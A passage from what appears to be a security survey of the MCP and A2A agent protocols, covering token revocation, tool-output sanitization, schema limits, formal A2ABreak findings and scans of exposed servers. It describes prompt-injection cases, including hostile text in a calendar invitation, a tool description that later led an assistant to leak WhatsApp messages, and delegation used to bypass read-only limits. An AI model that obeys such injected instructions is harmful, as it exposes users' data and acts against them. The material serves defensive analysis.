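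Over an eight-hour night, an agent renews 60-minute tokens 7 times and five-minute tokens 95 times. If 10,000 agents run continuously, the authorization server handles about 3 renewals a second with 60-minute tokens and 33 with five-minute tokens. Introspection with a 30-second cache takes up to 333 queries a second for the same agents. That is ten times as many requests as five-minute tokens need, but a revoked token can keep working for only one tenth as long. Several newer proposals try to avoid this trade-off between server load and revocation delay.

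Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorization server. If it is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access, while most of those with 60-minute tokens keep working. With rotation, if the reply to a renewal gets lost, the client still holds the old refresh token, and using it again can look like theft.

All the figures in the table assume that the refresh token also stops working at 12:10. If the authorization server cancels only the access token, as RFC 7009 allows, a calendar server that uses introspection rejects that token with a 401 by 12:10:30. The client treats this as an ordinary expiry and uses its refresh token to get a new access token, valid until about 13:10. It can then repeat the process. Neither introspection nor a five-minute lifetime prevents this, because the new token is valid.

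Access ends sooner in the opposite case, where the user's request cancels the refresh token but the authorization server can't revoke access tokens. The agent keeps its current access token until 13:00 and can't renew it. In both cases, MCP doesn't require anyone to cancel the calendar server's own token at the calendar company, and a stream already open at 12:10 is a separate problem.

### Permissions granted in the middle of an A2A task

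When an A2A agent pauses a task to ask for further authorization, the client agent has to obtain it. Dana's scheduling agent, for instance, might need approval to cancel a meeting that belongs to Dana's manager. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person who can decide.

Under the A2A Protocol specification, an agent that has paused to wait for a credential SHOULD receive it over a secure channel outside the A2A conversation. The parties can agree to send it through the conversation instead, but that can expose it to every agent in the chain. The specification therefore recommends binding a credential sent this way to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it.

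In version 1.0 of A2A, the section on mid-task authorization ends at 7.6.3 and has no rule on how long the resulting permission lasts. The working draft adds section 7.6.4, which AGNTCY quoted in August 2026. Under it, A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of what the agent receives. The implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension MUST define its meaning and scope. An agent MUST NOT treat a pause for authorization as permission for anything, and it must not assume that a credential covers later messages in the same task unless one of those three provides for it.

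The last rule offers real protection. If Dana's manager approves one cancellation at 12:10, the scheduling agent may not assume at 12:20 that the same credential covers a second. But implementations need to define only "meaning and scope". On a strict reading, an implementation could define a permission to cancel meetings with no expiry date or means of revocation and still comply.

A2A has eleven operations, including one for cancelling a task, but none revokes a credential. The text on mid-task authorization does not require a permission to end when the task that prompted it ends.

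MuleSoft, which sells integration software, documents how its A2A gateway handles these permissions. If the gateway finds no second token for the user, it pauses the task and requests one. The client returns the token inside a message, and the gateway caches it for that user's later requests. The draft permits this reuse because it leaves the matter to the implementation. Reuse saves the user from repeated prompts, but it also allows a permission the user gave for one task to be used for another.

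### Long jobs and keys without an expiry date

An hour is long enough for a user who asks one question about Friday, but agents often work for longer. In an example from the A2A specification, a client requests a sales report and gives the remote agent a credential to present when it reports back. The remote agent accepts the job at 11:00 and sends its notification at 18:30. A 60-minute token issued at 11:00 would have expired at 12:00. The client must therefore supply a longer-lived credential or arrange a replacement. The A2A object that carries this credential has fields for its type and value but none for its expiry.

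Longer jobs also give an agent more time to accumulate scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation connects MCP's July 2026 guidance on keeping scopes and obtaining refresh tokens with long-running tasks that need additional privileges along the way. Each rule is sensible on its own, since an overnight job can fail for lack of a token. Together, they allow the agent to keep every scope it has gathered while the person who could revoke its access is asleep.

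MCP's Tasks extension, which handles long-running work, permits a server to use a task's identifier as a bearer token for stored state. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules must still check an access token on every request. On a server without authorization, the identifier may be the only credential, and MCP's rules on token lifetime and renewal do not apply to it. Mindgard (2026), a security company, searched the extension's text for words such as "auth", "owner" and "identity" and found none.

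Static API keys often have no expiry date. A2A's description of an API key includes its name and location but has no field for an expiry date. A key supplied to a local MCP server may also lack an expiry date, because MCP's token rules do not cover it.

If the agent in the 12:10 example had used a static key, its access would not have ended at 13:00. A service that looks up each key in its own database can refuse a deleted key on the next call, which is faster than waiting for a signed token to expire. But someone has to notice the problem and delete the key. If several programs share the key, deleting it cuts them all off, which is a reason to delay.

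*AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns that companies are connecting agents to production systems without consistent rules for revocation. It bases this on industry reporting, protocol roadmaps and vulnerability disclosures. The MCP and A2A specifications allow such inconsistency. One compliant authorization server might issue five-minute tokens and cancel a whole grant within seconds, while another issues tokens that last a year. Finding out which is typical, and how many servers still rely on static keys, requires looking at servers in use.

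## What the specifications require for content that tools return

Access tokens control requests, so MCP has separate rules for the content that tools return. Most of the strict ones apply to the server.

### What a server can send

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool to return text, images, audio, links to further material, or the material itself. Each item can carry notes on its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. A result can also contain structured content, which is JSON data that programs can read directly.

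A failed call also returns text. If the assistant tries to move a meeting to a past date, the calendar server returns an error message, and the client SHOULD pass it to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again. MCP relies on the model acting on some of the text that servers return, so a host can't simply tell the model to ignore every request in a tool result.

The model receives tool names and descriptions before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits, a security firm, warns that a malicious description can steer the model before the user has any call to approve.

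Servers can also attach four behaviour labels to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether the client can safely repeat a call, and whether it deals with outside people or systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no labels, the specification sets worst-case defaults for all four, but clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

### Duties of the server and the client

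The July 2026 text divides the work as follows:

| Duty | Party | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize tool outputs | Server | MUST |
| Declare an output schema | Server | Optional |
| Return structured results that match a declared schema | Server | MUST |
| Check structured results against the schema | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate results before the model receives them | Client | SHOULD |
| Treat behaviour labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Client | MUST |
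| Show the user a tool's inputs before the call | Client | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol has the same requirements to sanitize and validate, and the working draft of the next revision keeps them.

The first duty in the table is hard to test because the tools page does not define "sanitize". A web developer can sanitize text before putting it in a page by removing or neutralizing the specific characters that browsers treat as code. Language models have no reserved characters for instructions, so any sentence might work as an instruction.

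Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* documents the security company's own MCP server and offers one reading of the duty to sanitize output. The server cleans text in three stages, but it does not block a rule description containing a command for a model to ignore its previous instructions. Zscaler considers such commands a problem for the model to handle. Nothing on the tools page clearly contradicts this reading.

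The duty to sanitize also falls on the server, which may itself be the attacker. Sanitizing helps when an honest calendar server relays a stranger's invitation, but a hostile server will not remove its own hostile text. The host is better placed to protect the user because it receives the results from every server, but validation by the host is only a SHOULD, again without a definition of what is valid. Some companies add a check outside the protocol. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, describes a program between the agent and its servers that scans each response for prompt injection and leaked credentials, and can block, clean or log it.

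The rule on labels is a MUST, but its effect depends on which servers a client trusts. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust any server that the user has installed. An installed server can therefore label a tool that deletes data as read-only, and such a client may then skip the confirmation prompt. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

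The Model Context Protocol sets a firmer rule for web addresses than for text. In a passage on login pages, it requires clients to sanitize and validate all addresses they receive from servers. A program can do this reliably because it can check whether an address starts with "https" or points into a private network.

### What a schema check can catch

Suppose the calendar server has a tool that summarizes a day. Its output schema declares an object with one required text field, "summary", which might contain "Two meetings, free after three". The client checks that the result is an object with a "summary" field containing text, and the result passes.

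A week later, the calendar contains an invitation from a stranger. Its summary field contains a request to the model for something the user never asked for. The client runs the same checks, and this result also passes.

A validator checks only whether a tool's result is a value that the schema permits. If a field can hold any text, both a summary and a hostile sentence will pass. JSON Schema, the language in which developers write these schemas, can express types, lengths, patterns and lists of permitted values, but it can't express who a sentence is meant for or what request it contains.

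Narrower fields do better:

| What the schema permits in the field | Ordinary value | Sentence addressed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | Passes | Passes |
| Text of at most 80 characters | Passes if short enough | Passes if short enough |
| A number of free hours | Passes | Fails |
| Only "free", "busy" or "tentative" | Passes | Fails |

A schema can therefore protect the model when a tool doesn't need to return free text. To find an open hour on Friday, the assistant needs only one of three words for each hour, and a strict schema would keep the invitation's wording out of the result. A schema this strict doesn't work when the user asks what a meeting is about, because the answer requires free text. A schema also can't detect a false answer, such as "free" for an hour that is taken.

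The schema also has to forbid unlisted fields, because JSON Schema permits them by default. The schema for Model Context Protocol's example weather tool lists temperature, conditions and humidity but doesn't forbid other fields, so a result with an added text field would pass validation.

Even a strict schema may not cover what the model reads, because it applies only to structured content. For older clients, a tool SHOULD also send the same data as text. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a page for Python developers, describes this text as the copy for the model. The specification does not require clients to compare the two copies. In one of its examples, the structured content is a list of two users, while the text is an English sentence about them. A client could validate the list and then give the model the sentence, which the schema does not cover. A host can avoid this by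 generating the model's text from the validated fields.

In many cases the client has nothing to check. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular servers, found that 18 return only unstructured content. The official Python software development kit creates schemas automatically, but for a function that returns text, the schema describes only an object with a single text field, the weakest case in the table. Structured content previously had to be a JSON object, but the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol allows any JSON value, including a bare string.

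A server that declares a schema MUST follow it, but some don't. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structuredContent`*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, reports that Xcode's server declared a schema with one text field but returned no structured content. Fixing this implementation flaw would give clients a field to validate, but that field would still accept any text.

### Where a result came from

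For remote servers, MCP relies on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. TLS lets the client verify the server's domain and detect changes to data in transit. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that the protocol itself is "unaware of message integrity". TLS protects data only within one connection and leaves no proof in the message that it is unaltered. If an employer runs a gateway between the assistant and the calendar server, the assistant's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, and the assistant can't tell whether the gateway altered a result. The assistant also can't tell whether the calendar server altered what it received from the calendar company.

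The NSA recommends adding digital signatures to messages that need protection. The sender computes a signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. The NSA also recommends expiry times and replay protection, so that nobody can present an old result as a new one. The rules for tool results published in July 2026, two months after this advice, include no signature.

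If the calendar company signed each entry, the assistant could detect any change made after signing. But the company would also sign the stranger's invitation, since it would sign everything it stores. A valid signature would show that the text was unaltered since signing, but not whether the model should follow it.

MCP also leaves it to the host to record where a result came from. The host knows which server sent a result because it has a separate connection to each one, but the tools page does not require it to keep that information with the text once the text enters the model's context. Tool names do not reliably identify the server, since two servers may each offer a tool called "search". A client that merges their tool lists SHOULD distinguish the two tools, for example with a prefix, but it SHOULD NOT rely on the server's own name to do so, since another server may share that name.

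Even a complete record of which server returned each passage would not show who wrote it. A mailbox search, for example, can return ten messages from ten senders in one block of text. The optional annotations on each item cover audience, priority and modification time, but not authorship. If the server returns a document as an embedded resource, the result includes an address for the document, but the server supplies that address.

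MCP also does not separate servers from one another inside the model's context. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although the two servers were not connected. The description was harmless at installation and changed after the server's second use. A server may change its tools at any time, and the NSA notes that clients often accept these changes without asking the user again.

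### What A2A requires for artifacts

A2A calls the output of a task an artifact. An artifact has one or more parts, each holding text, the bytes of a file, a web address or structured data. Agents SHOULD return results as artifacts and keep messages for communication. For example, Dana's scheduling agent would return a free hour in an artifact but use a message to ask which Friday the user meant. The client agent can use this distinction as a starting point for separating data from requests. But messages and artifacts can contain the same kinds of parts, so an artifact can also hold a sentence addressed to the client's model.

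A2A constrains the format of returned content less than MCP does. An agent declares the media types it can return, such as plain text or JSON, and the client can list the types it accepts. A skill's entry in the Agent Card has no field for an output schema, so the card does not define which fields a JSON result will have.

The firmest rules on content are in the A2A Protocol's registration text for its own media type. Implementations MUST validate content against the protocol's schema, sanitize "user-provided content" to prevent injection attacks, and validate file references. The schema accepts any string in a text part and any JSON value in a data part, so validation against it can't filter out hostile text. It is also unclear whether another agent's artifact counts as user-provided content. The media type is intended for only one of A2A's three standard ways of carrying messages, so it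 is unclear whether these requirements apply to agents that use the other two.

For integrity, A2A requires encrypted connections in production and lets operators sign their Agent Cards. Clients SHOULD verify a card's signature if it has one. The signature covers the operator's claims about the agent but doesn't prove that they are true. It doesn't cover the agent's artifacts, whose format has no signature field, although an extension could add one.

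### How far the designers' argument goes

Tools are useful because a model can combine their results, which gives MCP's maintainers a serious reason to leave content rules loose. An assistant that reads an invitation to a conference in Lisbon can look up flights, check the budget and reply to the organizer. Model Context Protocol argues that the risk also depends on which tools are combined in a session. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe for an agent that can't send anything, but much less safe for one that can.

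A server's developer can't assess how its tools will combine with those on other servers. Suppose a user connects five servers with ten tools each. One tool's result can then influence a call to a different tool in 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways, and 50 × 40 = 2,000 of these cross from one server to another. A protocol that blocked all 2,000 would be safer, but it would also block legitimate tasks that need several servers, such as booking a flight.

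Safe text has no general definition. A message from Dana asking to cancel Friday's meeting may be something the user wants the assistant to handle, or it may come from someone who has taken over Dana's account. To distinguish these cases, a validator would need information about what the user wants and who really sent the message. If MCP required clients to reject all hostile text, no client could comply. The maintainers advise developers to rely on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees, since these can limit the damage even when an attacker has misled the model.

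This argument justifies the lack of a precise content check, but it does not apply to origin and integrity, because a program can record which connection delivered a passage, or verify a signature, without interpreting the text. MCP could require hosts to keep the server's identity with each result for as long as the text stays in the context. Hosts already have this information, and testers could check compliance.

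Such a record would let a host enforce useful rules. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if they perform critical actions. The agent then avoids mixing red and blue tools. Since the agent's developer assigns the colours, a dishonest server can't make itself look safe. However, an assistant that has just read a stranger's invitation can't then delete a meeting, even if the user asked for both. A host could ask the user to approve the deletion instead of blocking it.

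Recording origin within a result is harder because the host needs the mailbox server to report who wrote each message, and a hostile server can report false authors. A draft summarized on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* would add attribution and sensitivity labels to results, including separate labels for each item in a list, and require sensitivity markers to persist as data moves through a session. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, and Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool labels can only make recommendations.

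Omitting signatures is easier to justify than omitting records of origin. Someone has to issue, publish and replace the keys, and on a direct connection a signature from the same server adds little to TLS at the moment of delivery. Signatures become valuable when a result passes through a gateway, or when an investigator later needs to prove what a server sent. It is therefore reasonable to make them optional, as A2A does for Agent Cards, but MCP's rules for tool results do not define even an optional signature.

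The maintainers' guidance suggests that if a protection works only when a label is true, it should go in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead of among the tool labels. Records of origin and signatures fit that description, so the guidance is a reason to keep them out of the labels, but not to leave them out of MCP.

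## What formal analysis finds when every party complies

A loose rule in a specification does not always make harm possible, because another requirement or an optional safeguard may prevent it. Formal analysis can sometimes show whether harm is possible. Researchers describe the protocol in a precise language, then have a program search for a series of permitted steps that breaks a stated security property.

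Lotfi and colleagues formally analyzed version 1.0 of A2A in their A2ABreak study. They applied their strict definition of full compliance, described earlier, to every party, including the attacker. The attacker has a valid login, can't break encryption, and sends only messages that A2A permits. It can act as a client, a remote agent, or an agent in the middle of a delegation chain.

In this analysis, a vulnerability is a triple V = (π, ρ, φ), where π is a sequence of steps that compliant parties can carry out, ρ is the security property it violates, and φ is the missing rule or mechanism that would have prevented the violation. A finding counts only if the specification itself states ρ as a goal and contains no requirement, however weak, that blocks π. For example, an outsider reading a user's tasks without logging in would not count, because A2A requires agents to authenticate every request.

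### From the specification to eleven findings

The A2ABreak pipeline uses language models to extract the specification's data structures in one pass and its requirements in another. Merging and checking the results produced 929 statements. Only 283 describe a change from one condition to another, such as a task moving from "working" to "waiting for authorization". The pipeline used these to build a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. The first version had 38 states and 245 transitions, many of them duplicates. The final version has 37 states and 76 transitions.

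A language model then searched this map for weaknesses, such as a sensitive transition with no authorization check. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and a verification step rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevent the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 reviewed candidates were correct, a precision of 73.3%.

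The study also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of all real gaps that the tool finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 0.733, an F1 score of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%. Nobody knows how many gaps A2A has in total, so that recall can only mean that the tool kept every real gap among its own candidates. The score is therefore no evidence that the list of eleven is complete.

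In a separate benchmark of 14 protocols with hand-checked state machines, the pipeline recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, the search could not have found some gaps. The manual review protects against false findings but does little about missed ones.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and the same criteria. Two runs produced nine candidates, which all failed verification, mostly because an existing rule prohibited the attack. This supports building the map first, although the test was small, with one model and two runs against the pipeline's five.

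One full pass of the pipeline cost about $41 in model fees, and each finding took about 15 person-minutes or less to verify. Earlier work on mobile network specifications needed roughly 2,800 person-hours of expert annotation. The pipeline needs so little money and time that A2A's maintainers could repeat the analysis for every release.

Five of the eleven findings bear directly on access, tokens or returned content:

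| Finding | What A2A does not require | Machine-checked model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation contexts without owners | A check that the caller may use the conversation it names | Alloy |
| Loss of identity along a delegation chain | A record of who started the request and which agents passed it on | TLA+ |
| Permissions that grow during a task | A limit on what an agent collects over several pauses | None |
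| Streams that continue after revocation | Closing a stream when its recipient loses access | None |
| Unattested skill claims | Outside confirmation that an agent has the skills it lists | Alloy |

The other six concern the keys behind signed Agent Cards, results sent in pieces, simultaneous access to a task, unverified notification addresses, circular delegation, and paused tasks that never time out.

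Alloy and TLA+ are modelling languages with automatic checkers. Alloy's checker tries every arrangement of a limited number of objects, while TLA+'s explores every state that a finite model can reach. Lotfi and colleagues included A2A's existing protections in their models of three findings, and the checker still found a violation in each. It found none after they added their proposed rule, which shows that the rule works in the model at the sizes checked.

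### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks and messages under a context identifier, which lets an agent remember earlier parts of a conversation. Suppose the user's assistant has been arranging job interviews through Dana's scheduling agent, and a colleague's agent, which has its own valid login, has learned the conversation's identifier. A2A has no rule that ties the conversation to the user, so the scheduling agent may accept a new task in it from the colleague's agent and may reveal the candidates' names in its answer. The colleague's messages would also join the history that shapes the scheduling agent's later answers to the user.

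The A2A Protocol's recommendations make this more likely. Agents SHOULD treat everything with the same identifier as one session and SHOULD use the shared context to give relevant answers. A fully compliant agent follows every SHOULD, so it has a reason to draw on the morning's history.

The attacker must know a valid identifier. Guessing a long random one is infeasible, so it would have to leak, for example through a log. But some identifiers are easier to guess. An account published by the Agentic AI Foundation describes a team that runs A2A in production and builds its identifiers from the application, the user and the session so that the remote agent knows who is asking. The team controls both agents, and one downstream agent still reads data with the user's token, which limits what an attacker could reach with a false identifier. Anyone who copied the format without those protections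 would be using a partly predictable identifier as proof of identity.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the authorization rules in section 13.1 of the specification cover only task operations. AGNTCY reads the same section as requiring a check on every operation. The text supports AGNTCY, since it requires a check on every request and mentions "other resources" besides tasks. But the agent only has to check a request against its own access model, which need not give conversations owners. The finding therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that A2A requires a check when the colleague's message arrives, but not a check of who owns the conversation.

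A2A's developers had already discussed this gap. In March 2026 the developer amit-raut submitted a security fix for A2A's Python software kit, with an optional check that would record the first caller in each conversation, or "context", and refuse anyone else. One contributor replied that A2A does not require a context to belong to a single user and that its authorization model is "entirely up to the agent developer". A project member added that the kit never uses the context identifier to fetch or store data. The kit passes it to the agent's own code, which can also check who has logged in and restrict access on that basis.

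Lotfi and colleagues would not accept this defence, because their method does not count leaving a matter to implementers as a deliberate design choice. The disagreement is about what counts as a protocol flaw. Each of the eleven findings shows that compliance does not guarantee protection, but none shows that every compliant agent is exposed. For example, a scheduling agent that checks the logged-in user before loading any history is both compliant and safe.

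Leaving the check to developers is still risky. The project member in that discussion also reported fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code, which other developers are likely to copy.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a rule that binds each context to the authenticated caller that created it. The agent would have to reject anyone who is neither the owner nor a participant the owner has authorized. Adding this rule removed the violation in Alloy. A real agent must also store the ownership record durably. An automated reviewer of amit-raut's proposal pointed out that the record was only in memory, so another caller could take over a conversation after a restart. Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity findings to A2A's maintainers and are working with the project's steering committee on changes to the specification.

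### Losing track of who asked

Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange a client visit. The assistant gives the job to a planning agent, which delegates the room booking to a third agent. The room agent needs access to the employer's booking system, so it pauses its task and asks for authorization. The request goes back through the planning agent and the assistant to the user.

Each A2A agent authenticates only the party directly before it, so the user sees a request that appears to come from the assistant. No standard field identifies the room agent or shows how many agents are involved, and the booking system's authorization server lacks this information too. Lotfi and colleagues find that, as a result, people and authorization servers decide whether to grant access without knowing who will receive it, and a malicious planning agent can keep and reuse a credential that passes through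 it.

The theft depends on how the credential is sent. By default, the room agent receives it directly, outside the conversation, so the planning agent never holds it. For credentials sent through the chain, A2A advises binding each one to the agent that requested it. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can do this because the protocol doesn't identify that agent. Their objection is good but has less force for direct delivery. The uninformed approval is a problem in both cases, because the explanation of the request reaches the user through the planning agent.

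The production team mentioned above ran into the same omission. Without the original user's identity, its remote agent would answer as a general service account, although the correct answer can depend on the user's team and region. The team wants A2A to have a standard place to state who is asking. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also lists preserving the original requester's identity among the needs of agent call chains.

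Lotfi and colleagues propose that every authorization request carry a signed record of its originator and delegation chain. In their TLA+ model, this restored the property that the existing rules had failed to guarantee. The user could then see that the request came from the room agent through the planning agent, but would still have to judge whether to trust those agents.

### Permissions that accumulate and streams that stay open

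Lotfi and colleagues list the growth of an agent's permissions during pauses in a task as an elevation of privilege, citing A2A's rules for mid-task authorization. These rules let an agent pause for authorization and resume any number of times. They do not limit the agent's combined permissions or require it to give up one grant before asking for the next.

For example, Dana's scheduling agent might ask at 12:10 to read a manager's calendar, at 12:20 to cancel a meeting, and at 12:30 to email the participants. Each request looks modest, but by 12:30 the agent may hold all three permissions. The working draft's rule against assuming that an approval covers later messages would help, but A2ABreak analysed version 1.0.0, so its results do not show how much.

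The finding on streams covers a case that the earlier example of a token revoked at 12:10 did not address. An A2A agent can report progress over a stream, a connection that stays open while the agent sends updates. The client authenticates when it opens the stream. A2A requires agents to authenticate every incoming request, but the later updates are part of the response to that one request.

Suppose the client opened the stream at 11:55 and the task runs until 18:30. The specification requires the stream to close when the task ends, but has no rule for when the client loses access. Updates could therefore continue for 6 hours and 20 minutes after the revocation. Five-minute tokens would not help, because the client doesn't need to present a new token to keep receiving updates. A2A also requires an agent with several open streams for a task to send every update to all of them. The agent can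 close the revoked client's stream first, but the specification doesn't require it to.

The exposure is narrower than with a stolen token. The client can keep reading updates about one task, but any new request still has to pass authentication.

### Skills that nobody has confirmed

Agents choose partners based partly on the skills listed on each candidate's Agent Card. The candidate's operator writes this list, and A2A gives no one else a way to confirm it. An agent that falsely advertises payroll expertise could receive confidential salary data and return invented results without any message violating the protocol.

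A signed card can still contain false claims, and the signature identifies the publisher only if the client gets the key from a trustworthy source. A2A allows the signature to include the web address of the key that verifies it. Lotfi and colleagues list the lack of a proper trust model for these keys as a separate finding.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a trusted third party sign a statement about each skill, and that clients verify this statement before delegating sensitive work. In Alloy, this prevented clients from delegating based on an unsupported claim. They acknowledge that the statement would not cover what the agent does while running, so a competent payroll agent could still copy the data.

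Of the five findings, this one is the least specific to A2A, because any directory in which businesses describe themselves has the same problem. It is also less clear that the finding meets the study's own test, which requires a violation of a stated goal of the specification. The A2A Protocol's stated purpose for signatures is to show that a card is authentic and unaltered, and an honestly signed card that lists false skills still meets that purpose.

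### What earlier proofs about OAuth cover

MCP takes most of its authorization from OAuth, which researchers have studied formally for much longer. Lotfi and colleagues describe *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), by Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, as the first comprehensive formal analysis of OAuth. The paper uses a Dolev–Yao attacker, which can read, block and replace network messages but can't break cryptography.

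While trying to prove OAuth secure, Fett and colleagues discovered new attacks, including the mix-up attack that MCP's issuer check now addresses. They then proved security properties for a corrected version, assuming that implementers follow known security recommendations. In broad terms, these properties mean that an attacker cannot access an honest user's resources or log in as that user.

The proof relies on a correction for mix-up attacks, which requires the client to learn which authorization server sent a response. MCP only recommends that authorization servers include their name in responses, so a compliant MCP system can lack this protection, in which case the proof does not apply to it.

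Some clients identify themselves to an authorization server with a signed statement instead of a secret. *Audience Injection Attacks* (Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, 2025) showed that the standards did not tie this statement firmly enough to the server meant to receive it. A malicious authorization server could therefore obtain a statement that an honest one would accept, and use it to impersonate the client.

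This matters for MCP because its clients connect to many authorization servers, some of them unfamiliar. A client with a metadata document uses the same web address as its identifier everywhere and, as AGNTCY explains, can publish its public keys there. If it signs statements for several servers with the same key, the audience named in each statement is the main safeguard against one server using that statement at another.

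There is less formal work on MCP's own rules. Lotfi and colleagues credit Maloyan and Namiot with identifying three architectural vulnerabilities in MCP, but they cite no proof about its authorization. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) argue that analysing MCP and A2A separately prevents rigorous analysis of systems that use both. For example, an assistant may have a read-only token for the calendar server but also have permission to send requests to Dana's scheduling agent, which has full access to the same calendar through MCP. If the scheduling agent deletes a meeting at the assistant's request, every MCP token check succeeds and every A2A message is valid, but the assistant has bypassed its read-only limit. Lotfi and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

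### What the models leave out

A state machine shows that a harmful sequence is possible, but not how often it happens. The risk from ownerless conversations depends on how many agents serve several users, how many of those skip the ownership check, and how often identifiers leak. A2ABreak measures none of these, and its eleven findings are not evidence that eleven kinds of attack are in use.

Lotfi and colleagues also did not reproduce their findings on running agents, which they propose as a next step. However, amit-raut reported confirming the context gap against version 0.3.25 of the Python kit, which predates A2A 1.0.

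The formal models also leave out the language model inside each agent. In a state machine, "the agent processes the message" is a single step, whatever the message contains. If a scheduling agent reads a malicious instruction in an invitation and deletes a meeting, it can pass through the same states as when the user asked for the deletion. Measuring how often agents obey such instructions requires experiments.

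Finally, because the analysis assumes that every party complies, it excludes every server that skips a required check, no matter how many are online. Attackers can use those servers too.

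## What is observed in deployed servers

To find out how many servers skip required checks, researchers have to connect to servers in use or read their code. The most detailed study of logins, released by Zhou and colleagues in May 2026, covers only MCP and leaves A2A to future work.

### How many servers require a login

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet services, for traces typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidate addresses. Their program sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

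| What the server requires from a caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Of the 4,740 servers that require authentication, 49% rely on static credentials, almost as many as use OAuth. The study did not test token lifetimes, refresh token rotation or revocation, so it does not show how long tokens last in practice.

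Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of network address and port as a server, so one firm can appear many times. They later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and found that 387 were duplicates. The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks.

Other scans give different rates, partly because they measure different things. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla once calls this the rate of unauthenticated servers, but a server without OAuth may still authenticate callers with an API key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the first contact with an authentication error, as many OAuth servers do, which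 probably raises the 91.8% figure.

Three days after that scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test runs and developers' laptops. With so much turnover, the second decimal place in these percentages means little.

The largest count of live servers comes from *MCP Servers on the Internet* by the scanning company Censys, which found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably comes from finding servers that were already online. It counted only servers that answered without a login, so its data can't show what share of all servers they make up.

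### What the open servers give away

Leaving a server open does harm only if the server has something worth protecting. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data.

One was a firm's customer database, meant for internal use but set up without a login. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported it, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510. MCP's current authorization rules would not have prevented this exposure, because authorization is still optional. The researchers do not give the size of their selection, so this one serious case cannot be used to estimate how common such exposures are.

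Censys did not call any tools, so its counts cover only what servers advertise, and a server can list its tools openly but refuse calls to them. About 90 servers listed tools whose names suggest they run commands on the machine. Another server seemed to offer a company's production settings and API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy or a test.

The security company Wiz also called some tools that read data. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of exposed servers list all their tools for an anonymous caller, about 42% return real data and about 10% give access to a sensitive system. The gap between 70% and 42% suggests that some of the 3,233 servers Zhou and colleagues counted as open would also refuse a call or return nothing of value.

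Wiz does not say how many servers it tested. If its 10% held for all 7,973 servers in the other study, about 800 would give access to something sensitive. But Wiz looked at servers that companies, including some in the Fortune 500, run in the cloud, and these probably include fewer hobby projects.

Wiz describes one server that returned a named person's retirement-account balance and another that returned an organisation's list of unfixed security problems. Each server held its own credentials for the system behind it and used them for whoever asked. This is a confused deputy problem in which the caller does not need to trick the server, because the server never checks who is calling.

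Wiz attributes open servers to old software, reporting that nearly all the servers it found use the first version of MCP, which had no authorization rules. Censys found that version on only 8.3% of services and the March 2025 version on 89.4%. Until July 2026, a client proposed a version when it connected, and the server accepted that version if it supported it. Each scanner's results may therefore partly reflect the version it proposed, so it remains unclear how many open servers are out of date.

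### The closer test of 119 servers

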